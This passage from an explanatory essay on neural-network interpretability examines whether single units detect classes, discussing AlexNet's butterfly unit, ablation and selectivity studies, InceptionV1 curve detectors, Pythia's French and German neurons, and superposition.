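A threshold between the two in the second row would give more hits than the first and fewer false alarms than the second. Judging by the precision and recall at those two, such a threshold could meet both conditions. But Gale and colleagues conclude that no hidden unit they examined deserves to be called an object detector. They also tested units in the networks VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier researchers had described as object detectors, and again found low hit rates and high false-alarm rates.

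The middle standard is not very demanding. A unit that only just meets it would still miss nearly half of the class, and nearly half of its strong activations would be on inputs outside the class. It therefore seems reasonable to require at least this much before calling a unit a detector. The invented adjective neuron meets the standard at its middle threshold. The real one, neuron 133, may or may not meet it, because its precision and recall are unknown.

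A unit that fails this test can still be useful, because a network can combine evidence from several units to recognise a butterfly reliably even if no single hidden unit can. The odds that a picture shows a Monarch are 1 to 580 before the unit's response is known. In the first row of the earlier table, the unit fires on 94.2% of Monarchs and 12.2% of other pictures, so its firing improves the odds by a factor of 7.7, to about 1 to 75. This is poor evidence on its own. But if four units were equally informative and their errors were independent, all four firing would bring the odds to about 6 to 1 in favour of a Monarch. Real units' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the network would need more than four.

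### A feature that butterflies share

A defender of the unit could say that it was never a Monarch detector. Perhaps it detects something that most pictures of Monarchs contain, such as orange patches between black lines. Many of its supposed false alarms would then be correct detections, as the invented adjective neuron's activation on "stone" may have been.

This is plausible, because units are sometimes selective for a class of object without responding to the whole object. Rafegas and colleagues found a neuron in the second convolutional layer of VGG-M, an image network also trained on ImageNet, that is highly selective for digital clocks. Neurons in that layer respond to an area of only 27 by 27 pixels, so the neuron can't be responding to a whole clock unless the clock is tiny. It must usually be responding to some detail that is common in pictures of digital clocks.

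Colour is an obvious candidate for such a feature. When Rafegas and colleagues converted ImageNet pictures to greyscale, the share that VGG-M misclassified rose from 27.5% to 51.1%. They also found a neuron for red mushrooms, which combines a colour with a kind of object.

But this defence makes the unit a detector of an orange and black pattern rather than of Monarchs, even if 59 of the 60 pictures that activate it most strongly show Monarchs. The defender also has to name the feature before checking the pictures, because every unit perfectly detects "whatever makes this unit fire".

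The 72 Monarch pictures that don't activate the unit are a good test of a proposed feature, because they should lack it. If the feature is orange and black wings, for example, the wings might be out of view or the light might have washed out their colour. If most of these pictures plainly show orange and black wings, the proposal is wrong, or at least incomplete. Among pictures of other things, those that activate the unit should contain the feature more often than those that don't. People should judge whether the feature is present without knowing the activations, and the sample should include moderate activations as well as the strongest ones.

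The simplest proposal, that the unit detects butterflies in general, could explain only about 7% of its false alarms. ImageNet has five other butterfly classes with at most 1,300 training pictures each, so firing on all of them would produce no more than 6,500 false alarms. The first row of the earlier table, which is closest to Gale and colleagues' own figure, lists 87,900. Any better proposal has to cover a much wider range of pictures.

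### Removing selective units

Whether fc6.1199 deserves its label is partly separate from whether networks benefit from units with high class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues tested the second question on a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (a collection of tiny photographs), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They ablated units by fixing their activations at zero and measured how much worse the network performed on new pictures. Fixing a unit at its average activation instead did more damage.

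If selective units were especially important, removing them would do more damage than removing other units. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

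Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalization, a training technique that rescales activations and usually improves results, lowered the selectivity of individual units. They suggested that highly selective units might harm a network. But they noted that they had measured selectivity for the network's output classes and not for features such as snow or wheels, so their results might not apply to feature detectors.

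Zhou and colleagues confirmed in a 2018 ablation study that a unit's selectivity doesn't predict how much overall accuracy falls when the unit is removed. In their AlexNet trained to classify scenes, removing more selective units lowered overall accuracy slightly less. But it lowered accuracy more on whichever class was most affected, and class selectivity predicted that loss fairly well. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over ten percentage points.

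As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of units, like those in the Network Dissection test. Removing a mixture did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a single unit, which suggests that individual units carry information about particular classes.

They also tried to predict which class would suffer most when a unit was removed. They trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of the network and tested it on units from two others. Using class selectivity alone, it predicted the right class for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. This is strong evidence that what a unit prefers is connected to what it contributes to, although the classifier was wrong for most units.

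Removing several units had a larger effect. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. The first five removals lowered accuracy on that class by 28 points on average, and the first ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of units at random made almost no difference.

### Training networks to be less selective

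All of these experiments remove units from a network that was trained with them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that such experiments can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. Other units may also compensate for the removed one.

Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. A network normally learns by reducing a single number, the loss, which measures its classification errors. They added a second term:

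loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity

With a negative α, selectivity increases the loss, so training pushes the network to be less selective. A positive α has the opposite effect. The calculation excludes the output layer because its units have to be selective for the network to give an answer. The table shows the results of reducing selectivity in three networks. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

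| Network and pictures | Average selectivity of hidden units | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | From 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of about 20 | About 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of 5 | 0.5% lower |
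| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of 10 | About 1% lower |

Increasing selectivity was harmful in every network. Even the smallest increase tested significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and the largest reduced it to about 25%.

The averages in the table are far below the butterfly unit's 0.92. A selectivity of 0.35 means that a unit's average activation on its preferred class is about twice its average on the others. Selectivity can't be negative, so when the average is close to zero, only a few units can be highly selective. In the ResNet20 with selectivity cut by a factor of 20, the average is about 0.01, so at most about 1% of the units in a typical layer could have a selectivity of 0.92. That network still classified pictures almost as well as before.

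The penalty might have only spread selectivity across combinations of units, which the index for single units does not measure. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These were more selective than single units, as expected from a search for the maximum, but their selectivity also fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it changed little. The penalty therefore seems to reduce selectivity in general, except perhaps close to the output.

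These results are convincing evidence that an image classifier can do without highly class-selective hidden units. They don't contradict Zhou and colleagues, because a network can rely on units that it could have learnt to do without. The results are probably more relevant to feature detectors than the caution from Morcos and colleagues suggests. In a scene classifier, a unit that fires on snow has a high average activation for ski resorts and a low one for kitchens, so a strong penalty on class selectivity would discourage snow units too.

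Researchers have studied how class selectivity affects robustness as well as accuracy. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks with less class selectivity are more robust to natural corruptions of their input. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023), the same line of work found that greater selectivity makes networks more robust to adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters a picture to cause a mistake.

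### Selective units early in training

Why do networks learn selective units if they can do without them? Ranadive and colleagues tracked a 50-layer ResNet through 90 epochs (passes through the training pictures) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

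They applied a penalty 20 times as strong as the one that had worked best for Leavitt and Morcos, but only to the early and middle layers. Applying the penalty from the start significantly lowered the network's final accuracy. When they introduced it after one epoch or later, the network did almost as well as one without a penalty. A network that had the penalty for only the first few epochs took more than 20 epochs to recover. Promoting selectivity during the early epochs did not help.

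Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units give the untrained network a crude shortcut. Early in training, the activations in the first and last layers are unusually similar, so the later layers may be passing on class information from the earlier ones. Most of the selectivity in the trained network's early and middle layers would then be left over from this period. They call this explanation speculative, and they tested it on only one type of network and one image dataset.

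In their ablations, the effect of removing a unit also depended on its layer. In the early and middle layers, removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random units, even during the first epochs. In the last group of layers, it did more damage throughout training. The butterfly unit is in AlexNet's third-last layer, so the late-layer result is probably more relevant, although AlexNet is much shallower than the network they tested.

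None of these ablation studies removed fc6.1199. Setting the unit to zero could not change AlexNet's output for the 72 Monarch pictures where it is already zero. For the other 1,169, it would show how often AlexNet still classifies the picture as a Monarch without the unit. Comparing the effect on these pictures with the effect on the tens of thousands of other pictures that activate the unit would show whether it contributes anything specific to butterflies.

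## Curve detectors in an image classifier

Tests of the butterfly unit depend on whichever photographs are in ImageNet, but researchers can draw whatever curves they need. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying ten units that they say detect curves, and tested them with drawings as well as photographs. The units belong to InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into classes.

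All ten curve detectors are in an early layer called mixed3b, or 3b. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that they respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and that each responds most strongly to a different orientation. One might respond to arcs like the top of a circle, and another to arcs like its left side. The team chose curves because they fall between first-layer edges, which researchers widely agree are detected, and later features such as heads or cars, which many doubt are.

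Cammarata and colleagues think it is easy to show that curves produce the units' strongest activations. They also claim that the units respond to curves rather than to something that often accompanies them, respond to many kinds of curve, have no other meaningful function, and together cover every orientation.

### Images optimised to excite a unit

Many of the photographs that most activate one of the units, 3b:379, show clocks. A unit that responded to clock hands or numerals could have much the same top photographs. To distinguish a curve detector from such a unit, researchers can use feature visualisation, a technique that Feucht and Bau trace to a 2009 proposal by Dumitru Erhan. A program starts with random pixels, then repeatedly calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

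For the curve units, the result is always a picture of a curve. Everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation, so the curve must be part of the cause. In a photograph of a clock, the unit could be responding to something else that appears alongside the curve. Cammarata and colleagues also rewarded the program for producing pictures that differed from one another and still got only curves, so the units probably don't respond about as strongly to anything else. But the method finds only the strongest stimuli, so it could miss a second kind of input that activates a unit weakly.

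The pictures also contain short lines at right angles to the curve, which the team calls "combing". The units respond slightly more when these lines are present, and nobody knows why. One suggestion is that many curves in photographs have them, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face.

### One unit from its strongest to its weakest activations

Cammarata and colleagues studied unit 379 over its whole range to find out what happens below the maximum, including the negative totals that the activation function replaces with zero. Across crops of photographs, each the size of the area the unit responds to, the average total is about −200. The unit fires on only 11% of the crops, and among these, higher activations become exponentially rarer.

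Nick Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of the activation scale, so that the rare strong activations were well represented. He used four labels:

- *curve*: an arc across most of the image, in roughly the unit's preferred orientation
- *imperfect curve*: a similar arc with a significant defect, such as being too flat or slightly off-angle
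- *unrelated*: no curve
- *opposing curve*: a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation

The labels separated cleanly by activation. The team charts each label's share at every activation level and describes the pattern without listing percentages. The strongest activations reliably come from curves, and weaker ones mostly from imperfect curves. Totals near zero come mainly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative totals mainly from opposing curves.

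However, sampling equally from each band makes the unit look better than it should, because most of its activations are weak. When the team weighted the labels by how often each activation level occurs, the strong activations became too rare to see on the chart. Most of the images labelled as curves were now ones where the unit fired weakly or not at all, which at face value means low recall.

Cammarata and colleagues attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves, so they give no precision-recall curve. Some arithmetic supports their caution. If activations above zero follow an exponential distribution, 5% of them are more than three times their average, which is about 0.55% of all cases. Suppose the labeller wrongly saw a curve in 1% of the cases where the unit is silent. Those errors would make up 0.89% of all cases and outnumber the strong activations, so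 even a perfect detector would seem to miss most curves. The unit's actual recall remains unknown, and this calculation doesn't show that it is high.

The team weighted each case by its activation, so an activation of 200 counts twice as much as one of 100. They call this the contribution to expected value and treat it as a rough estimate of how much each part of the activation range influences the rest of the network. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output.

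For an exponential distribution, the share of firings above a level *t* is e^(−t/m), where *m* is the average activation when the unit fires. Those firings contribute (1 + t/m) × e^(−t/m) of the total activation. The table applies these formulas to three ranges. The shares of curves are made-up values chosen to reproduce the 55%.

| Activation | Share of firings | Share of total activation | Curves of either kind (invented) |
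|---|---|---|---|
| High: more than 3 times the average | 5% | 20% | 95% |
| Middle: 1 to 3 times the average | 32% | 54% | 55% |
| Low: below the average | 63% | 26% | 25% |
| All firings | 100% | 100% | 38% by count, 55% by activation |

In this example, the unit's precision is 0.38 if every activation above zero counts as strong. The real figure may differ, but it must be below 0.55 if the share of curves rises with activation, as the hand-labelled images indicate. Unit 379 can therefore detect curves with very high precision at a high threshold even though much of its firing has some other cause.

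Weak activations are common because photographs contain few clear curves of the right size and orientation but many things that resemble part of one. The unit adds up evidence from points along an arc, so a straight edge or a corner that matches a section of the arc produces a small positive total. These partial matches look quite different from one another, so the inputs that activate the unit weakly are more varied than those that activate it strongly.

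Labelling errors probably add to the mixture. After labelling hundreds of images, Cammarata began to see afterimages of curves and could no longer trust his judgement of faint ones. The team therefore multiplied the activation of each unit in the previous layer by its weight to find its contribution to unit 379's total, then generated pictures that would excite the main contributors. These pictures showed subtle curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled unrelated, and the team concluded that in such cases the unit seems to be "a superhuman curve detector".

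That conclusion is premature. Many of the contributing units are curve and line detectors, so a picture made to activate them will tend to look like a curve even if noise activated them originally. The evidence would be more convincing if several people found the same faint curves in enlarged images without seeing the generated pictures.

### Drawn curves and tuning curves

Photographs vary in too many ways to show which property a unit responds to, so Cammarata and colleagues used a method from visual neuroscience. They drew curves with chosen orientations and radii, which let them plot a tuning curve, a graph of a unit's activation against one property of the stimulus.

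Some of these simple drawings activated a unit up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph did. The drawings contain no clocks, wheels or fur, so the unit can activate without them. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the unit responded to curves with a wide range of radii. It even responded somewhat to straight edges, which are like curves with an infinite radius.

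That response could also mean that the unit detects any edge in the right direction. The team tested this with angles made of two straight lines that meet at a corner. The unit responded when either line ran along the edge of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. When the team rounded the corner in steps, the strongest response increased each time. A simple edge detector would not respond more as the edges became less straight.

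The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or radius sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations. These failures are easier to attribute to the unit than the adjective neuron's response to "stone" is, because in that case the researcher may have picked the wrong class. The angle and radius of a drawn curve are known exactly, so a wrong label can't explain why a unit responds strongly to one curve and weakly to a nearly identical one.

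Drawings alone can mislead researchers. In the next layer, unit 4a:406 responds to drawings of upward-facing curves, but also to curves at two other angles. The other two angles are hard to explain without photographs, which show that the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans viewed at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues think the unit is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

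### Rotating a curve from one unit to the next

The team also rotated photographs that activated one of the ten units. As a photograph turned away from the unit's preferred orientation, the unit's activation fell along a bell-shaped curve, and the unit for the next orientation began to fire. This is good evidence that the units detect rotated versions of the same thing. If the first unit had been responding to a particular object in its usual position, rotation might have silenced it, but there would be no reason to expect another curve unit to start firing.

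The evidence that the curve detectors cover every orientation is weaker. The tuning curves of the ten units leave two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. The layer also contains "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two different orientations and help fill the gaps.

### Reading the weights and rebuilding the units

A unit could still respond to something that none of the photographs or drawings contained. Researchers can look for such a response by examining the weights, without guessing what the missing input might be.

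A curve unit in 3b gets most of its input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Each of these connects to it through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that when the earlier detector has a similar orientation to the curve unit, the positive weights form an arc. The unit's total input therefore rises when short pieces of curve lie one after another along that arc. Detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same positions. The whole pattern rotates from one curve unit to the next.

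These weights show no sign of a second cause of firing, but the researchers don't understand the role of many smaller weights. This interpretation also assumes that they have labelled the earlier units correctly. If an early "curve detector" also responds to fur, unit 379 may respond to fur too.

In the next layer, units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature receive input from the curve units, and the weights are arranged as one would expect. This is some evidence that the network uses the curve signal rather than ignoring it, as Harding requires. It doesn't show how much the final classification depends on curves, which ablation could test, as with the ski-resort units.

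The researchers might also have explained the large weights plausibly but missed something essential that the small ones did. To test their understanding, they built curve detectors without training. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a short program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the resulting curve units with the learned ones on drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations.

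The main explanation of the weights is therefore enough to build a curve detector. But the hand-built units are less robust to changes in colour and texture than the trained ones, so the explanation leaves out part of what the trained network does. A close match on drawings also doesn't establish that InceptionV1 would classify photographs equally well if the hand-built units replaced its own.

### Later tests and a challenge to the single unit

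Olah and colleagues also saw curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but called this evidence anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) has since repeated the tuning test in a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The study tested sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons. These features are directions in the network's activations that a second network has learned. Each curve feature in the second layer responded to a specific angle, and together the features covered all angles.

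The same network has a feature for L-shaped corners that fires only if the corner is well aligned with the grid of patches, and not if it is split between them. A test that always drew the corner in the middle of a patch would have made this feature look much more general than it is. Such tests therefore need to vary position as well as angle.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the original network and repeated the drawn-curve test. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. A double curve neuron separated mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. When Gorton increased the penalty that keeps most features inactive, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. InceptionV1 therefore seems to detect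 curves in the missing orientations too, using combinations of neurons that a search of individual neurons would miss.

The curve units may not be separate detectors. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Nick Cammarata, searched for groups of directions instead of single ones. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports their finding that the curve neurons all read from one continuous structure in the network's activations, a "curve manifold".

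In a simplified version, each orientation θ corresponds to the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. A neuron with preferred orientation φ computes how far the point lies in the direction φ, which is cos(θ − φ), and fires if the result exceeds a threshold. Ten such neurons would have overlapping, bell-shaped tuning curves, but the same circle would also work with eight or twenty. Fel and colleagues found that the real structure also has components that vary faster with the angle, which would allow narrower tuning curves.

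This finding is compatible with the earlier tuning curves, but it affects how the class should be understood. Orientation has no natural boundaries, so the researchers chose the limits of the class "curves within 45 degrees of this one" themselves. It may be more accurate to say that the ten units jointly measure a curve's orientation than that each detects its own kind of curve.

### Controlled tests for adjectives

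Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week studying the curve units. They note that they had understood the basics at first glance, and that an optimised image and some photographs are usually enough to reveal a unit's main function. Their first impression of the curve units was correct, but a first impression of the butterfly unit would have been wrong.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives another example from a ResNet. The pictures that most activated neuron 162 suggested two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". When the researchers tested each concept, the activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat.

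The full set of tests was possible for curves because a program can draw them and a few numbers, such as angle and radius, describe them. Adjectives have no such measurements, so the nearest equivalent to a drawn curve is a set of sentences that are identical except for one controlled change.

| Test with drawings | Possible equivalent for an adjective neuron |
|---|---|
| Change the radius but keep the orientation | Change the adjective but keep its role: "a very old bridge", "a very cheap bridge" |
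| Change the colour and texture | Keep the adjective but change the topic: "a very old bridge", "a very old debt" |
| Draw a curve that belongs to no object | Use an invented word as an adjective and as a verb: "it seems very dax", "it wants to dax" |
| Turn an angle into a curve in steps | Move from noun to adjective: "a stone bridge", "a wooden bridge", "an old bridge" |
| Rotate until another unit responds | Change "a quick reply" to "replied quickly" and look for an adverb neuron |

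The invented word is probably the most useful of these, because "dax" could not be on a list of adjectives that the neuron has memorised. The words that determine its part of speech, "very" and "to", come before it, so the test also works in a model that reads from left to right. A neuron that detects adjectives should fire in the first sentence but not in the second. If it fires in both, it may be responding to unfamiliar words, and if it fires in neither, it may respond only to familiar ones.

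These tests are still less precise than tests with drawings. A program can rotate a curve by one degree without changing anything else, but replacing "old" with "cheap" changes the word's meaning, spelling and frequency. "Very" might also activate the neuron regardless of the word that follows. Researchers would need to test many words in many sentence frames to average out such differences.

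## A French-text neuron and neurons that respond to several classes

The language of a text is an easier class to test than adjectives, because readers rarely disagree about whether a page is in French and nearly every token on a French page belongs to the class. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues searched language models and found a neuron that fires on French text and almost nowhere else. They also found neurons that seemed to detect a single phrase, such as "prime factors", but fired on many unrelated phrases when they ran more text through the model.

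### Probes limited to a few neurons

Gurnee and colleagues studied seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The smallest has 12,288 neurons and the largest 524,288. For each of more than 100 features, such as "is in French" or "is a verb", they trained probes that could use at most *k* neurons from one layer, with *k* ranging from 256 down to 1.

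A probe with *k* = 3 multiplies three activations by weights, adds the results and predicts that the feature is present if the total passes a threshold. A probe with *k* = 1 only applies a threshold to one neuron's activation, so it tests whether that neuron fires if, and ideally only if, the feature is present.

Choosing the neurons is hard because there are so many combinations. A layer of the smallest model has 2,048 neurons, which make about 2.1 million pairs and 1.4 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues therefore began with a shortlist of the neurons whose average activation differed most between members and non-members. Ranking neurons by this difference alone worked about as well as much slower methods. In the best layer for each model and feature, the top neuron had an average F1 of 0.83 on new text, and the top eight together averaged 0.89.

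A randomly chosen neuron had an F1 of 0.57 in the same comparison. If a fifth of the items are members of the class, labeling every item a member gives an F1 of only 0.33, so even random neurons carry a good deal of information about most features. An F1 of 0.6 from a one-neuron probe is therefore very weak evidence that the neuron is a detector.

### The French neuron

For the language experiments, the team used 28,084 passages of about 512 tokens each, in nine languages, from the proceedings of the European Parliament. They averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained probes to separate French passages from the rest. They worry that such a probe could detect a topic or a style instead of a language. Topic seems an unlikely explanation here, because the speakers discuss similar things in all nine languages, but parliamentary speeches alone can't show that a neuron also fires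 on French novels.

Averaging over a passage creates a different problem, because it hides which tokens the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 on French nouns and 0 on everything else, and a quarter of French tokens are nouns. Its average is 1 on French passages and 0 on the others, so it looks like a perfect detector of French. To rule this out, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the neuron's activation on every token and charted the activations inside and outside French text. They conclude that it fires almost only on tokens in a French context, though they don't give an F1 score for it in the text.

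They also compared activations on the same token in different contexts. The clearest example is a similar neuron for the programming language Go. It fires on "return" only in Go code, though many programming languages use the word. A neuron that responded to a fixed list of words would fire on "return" everywhere. There is no such evidence for the adjective neuron in the translation model.

Next they set the French neuron to zero on every token and measured the model's loss, the average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token). In the 70-million-parameter model, the loss on French passages rose by 8% on average, a large effect for one neuron out of 12,288, and the loss on other text barely changed. If the loss started at 3, an 8% rise would take it to 3.24, and the typical probability of the actual next token would fall from 5.0% to 3.9%.

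In the largest model, ablating one neuron raised the loss by 0.2%. The effect was 40 times smaller than in a model with 43 times fewer neurons. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the difference suggests that larger models spread the same function over more neurons. Ablating a neuron in a large model may therefore barely change the loss, even if the neuron detects its class well.

The French neuron also fires on French names, and on other tokens strongly associated with France, in text that is not in French. Gurnee and colleagues regard these as exceptions that prove the rule, but whether they are false alarms depends on how the signal affects the model's predictions. After a French surname in an English article, a signal for French could help predict the rest of the name, or it could wrongly raise the probability of French words. Ablating the neuron on those tokens alone would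 help decide. A rise in loss would mean that the firing was useful and that "French text" is too narrow a description of the class, while a fall would mean that the firing was an error.

The team does not claim to have proved that the neuron responds only to French. A rare second trigger would not show up in random samples or averages, so finding one would require searching billions of tokens, including kinds of text where French is unlikely.

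Llama 3.1 8B has neurons with narrower French labels. Arora and colleagues gave it a task that asked for opposites in nine languages. The contribution of a layer-26 neuron described as responding to French connectors or conjunctions averaged 3.19% of the total for answers in one language, evidently French, and 0.00% for the rest. Its contribution separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.00. Another neuron, described as responding to French tokens that indicate possession, had an AUC of 0.017, so its contribution was almost always lower in the French cases. As with Arora and colleagues' adjective neurons, these figures measure the neurons' effects on answers, not how much French text activates them.

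### A German neuron, and more than 200 others

The smallest Pythia model also has a German neuron. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, tested it on equal numbers of activations from German and English text. Its F1 reached 0.97, compared with 0.67 for labeling every activation German.

That score depends on the even split. If precision and recall are both 0.97, the neuron fires on 3% of the English tokens. In text that is 1% German, only about a quarter of the tokens it fires on would be German. However, most of those errors would disappear if the model combined the signal over a whole passage. If the neuron fires on 97 of 100 tokens in one passage and 3 of 100 in another, the first is almost certainly the German one. Errors by the butterfly unit in AlexNet can't be averaged out this way, because it outputs a single number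 for each picture.

Using English as the only alternative is a bigger limitation, because a neuron that fired on every language except English would do just as well on this test. Gurnee and colleagues used nine languages, including Dutch, which is much easier to confuse with German than with non-English text in general.

Quirke and colleagues could also track the neuron's development, because the makers of Pythia saved copies of the model throughout training. The neuron detected German long before the rest of the model came to depend on it. It had an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13, but fixing it at its average activation on English text raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20. By checkpoint 100, the increase was over 10%.

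The German neuron affects the output in two ways. Part of its signal goes straight to the final prediction, where it raises the probability of common German tokens. The rest goes through later neurons that complete common three-token German sequences only when the German neuron is active. Ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on sequences that Quirke and colleagues selected because those sequences depended on it.

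At some point in training, 229 neurons had an F1 of at least 0.85 for German. Most reached that score only briefly, much as class selectivity rose and fell early in the training of image networks. Ablating them one at a time mostly had no noticeable effect on either language, although a researcher who looked only at F1 would have called all of them German detectors.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that ablating a neuron that tracks a fact about people, such as their gender or occupation, had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about that fact. They suggest that other neurons carry the same information, or that an earlier part of the model has already computed the fact and the neuron merely responds to it.

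### Reading precision and recall

Uneven precision and recall can show whether a label is too narrow or too broad, and Gurnee and colleagues found an example of each in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. When they looked for passive verbs, they found a neuron with high recall and low precision, so the label was too narrow. The neuron fires on every passive verb, but also on prepositions next to them and on past participles that describe a noun. When they looked for verbs in general, they found a neuron with high precision and low recall, so the label was too broad. This neuron fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or several other kinds. Neither neuron responds to a standard grammatical category, and the researchers had to read the examples to find out what each one responds to.

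A neuron can score high on both measures and still have the wrong label. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers when the non-members were randomly chosen tokens. But in ordinary text, titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations, and section headings accounted for most of the rest. As in the politician example, the random sample contained too few section headings to affect the score much.

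Neurons for athletes showed a similar pattern. Each fired on the names of people who play one sport, but its average activation for every token in the vocabulary showed that it responds to words about the sport in general. The exception was the ice hockey neuron, which appears to respond to Canada.

### Neurons that respond to many phrases

Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 two-word phrases that mean something different from their parts, such as "social security" and "blood pressure". For each phrase, they collected 2,000 short passages that end with it, 4,000 that end with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that end with its second word preceded by a different word. They found many individual neurons, mostly in early layers, that distinguished passages ending in the full phrase from the others almost perfectly.

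On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fires on "factors" after "prime" and on part of the word "Covenant" after "International". You couldn't tell this from its strongest activations. In 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 were on part of German words that begin with "Schönhe". A researcher who read that list would probably label it a neuron for a German word, while someone who saw only the phrase test would label it a "prime factors" neuron.

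Neurons that respond to several classes are polysemantic, and the likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a combination of neurons, and each neuron belongs to many combinations. This causes interference, because a neuron that fires for one feature also gives a partial signal for the others that share it.

The three neurons that respond to "social security" each fire on other things too, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations can still detect the phrase. Suppose each neuron outputs 3 on "social security" and up to 5 on some other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of the three. The sum is then 9 on "social security" and at most 5 on anything else, so a threshold of 7 detects the phrase perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues got nearly perfect separation by adding the activations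 of the three real neurons.

This also explains how a neuron can have high recall for a class it doesn't specifically detect. A neuron that fires on every "social security" has a recall of 1 no matter what else it fires on. If it fires equally often on 199 other phrases, its precision is 0.5%. Its precision in the phrase test was high only because the non-members included none of those 199 phrases.

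Interference is harmless as long as features do not occur together. Gurnee and colleagues give a construction that stores several features as points on a circle, so that two coordinates are enough for all of them. With five features, the points are 72 degrees apart. Five neurons then read the coordinates, one for each feature, and each outputs

max(0, 1.447 × cos(angle between its own feature and the stored one) − 0.447)

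For the feature that is present, the angle is zero and the output is 1. For its two neighbours, 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 is zero. For the other two features, the total is negative, so they also output zero, and the neurons always recover the right feature.

When two features 144 degrees apart are present together, their points add up. The neuron for each feature receives 1.447 × (1 − 0.809) − 0.447, which is negative, so both neurons are silent. The neuron for the feature between them outputs 0.447, although that feature is absent. Two-word phrases never cause this kind of failure, because a token can complete only one of them at a time. French can accompany almost any other feature of a text, and a model has to infer it gradually from many small clues, so sharing neurons would cause more confusion. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work of Gurnee and colleagues, later said this contrast was one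 of the things the work had clarified for him, and judged that its results had largely held up.

In the construction, the two constants grow from 1.447 and 0.447 with five features to about 20.4 and 19.4 with 20. It therefore predicts that neurons that recover features from superposition will have large input weights and subtract a large constant. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the layers, where the phrase neurons are. They call it suggestive, since other things could produce the same pattern and the construction concerns how features are stored more than how neurons share them.

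A group of neurons can also represent a class without superposition. If a model has a separate neuron for the players of each sport, such as football or baseball, no single neuron detects athletes, but several together do. Researchers can distinguish this from superposition by checking which neurons fire together. Each athlete should activate only the neuron for one sport, whereas "social security" should activate all three of its neurons at once.

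Individual neurons can still be useful for explaining a model despite superposition. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, so an explanation in terms of neurons needs about as few parts as one in terms of those features. This finding concerns how many neurons matter to a behaviour, and each of those neurons may also fire for other reasons.

### One BERT neuron on three collections of text

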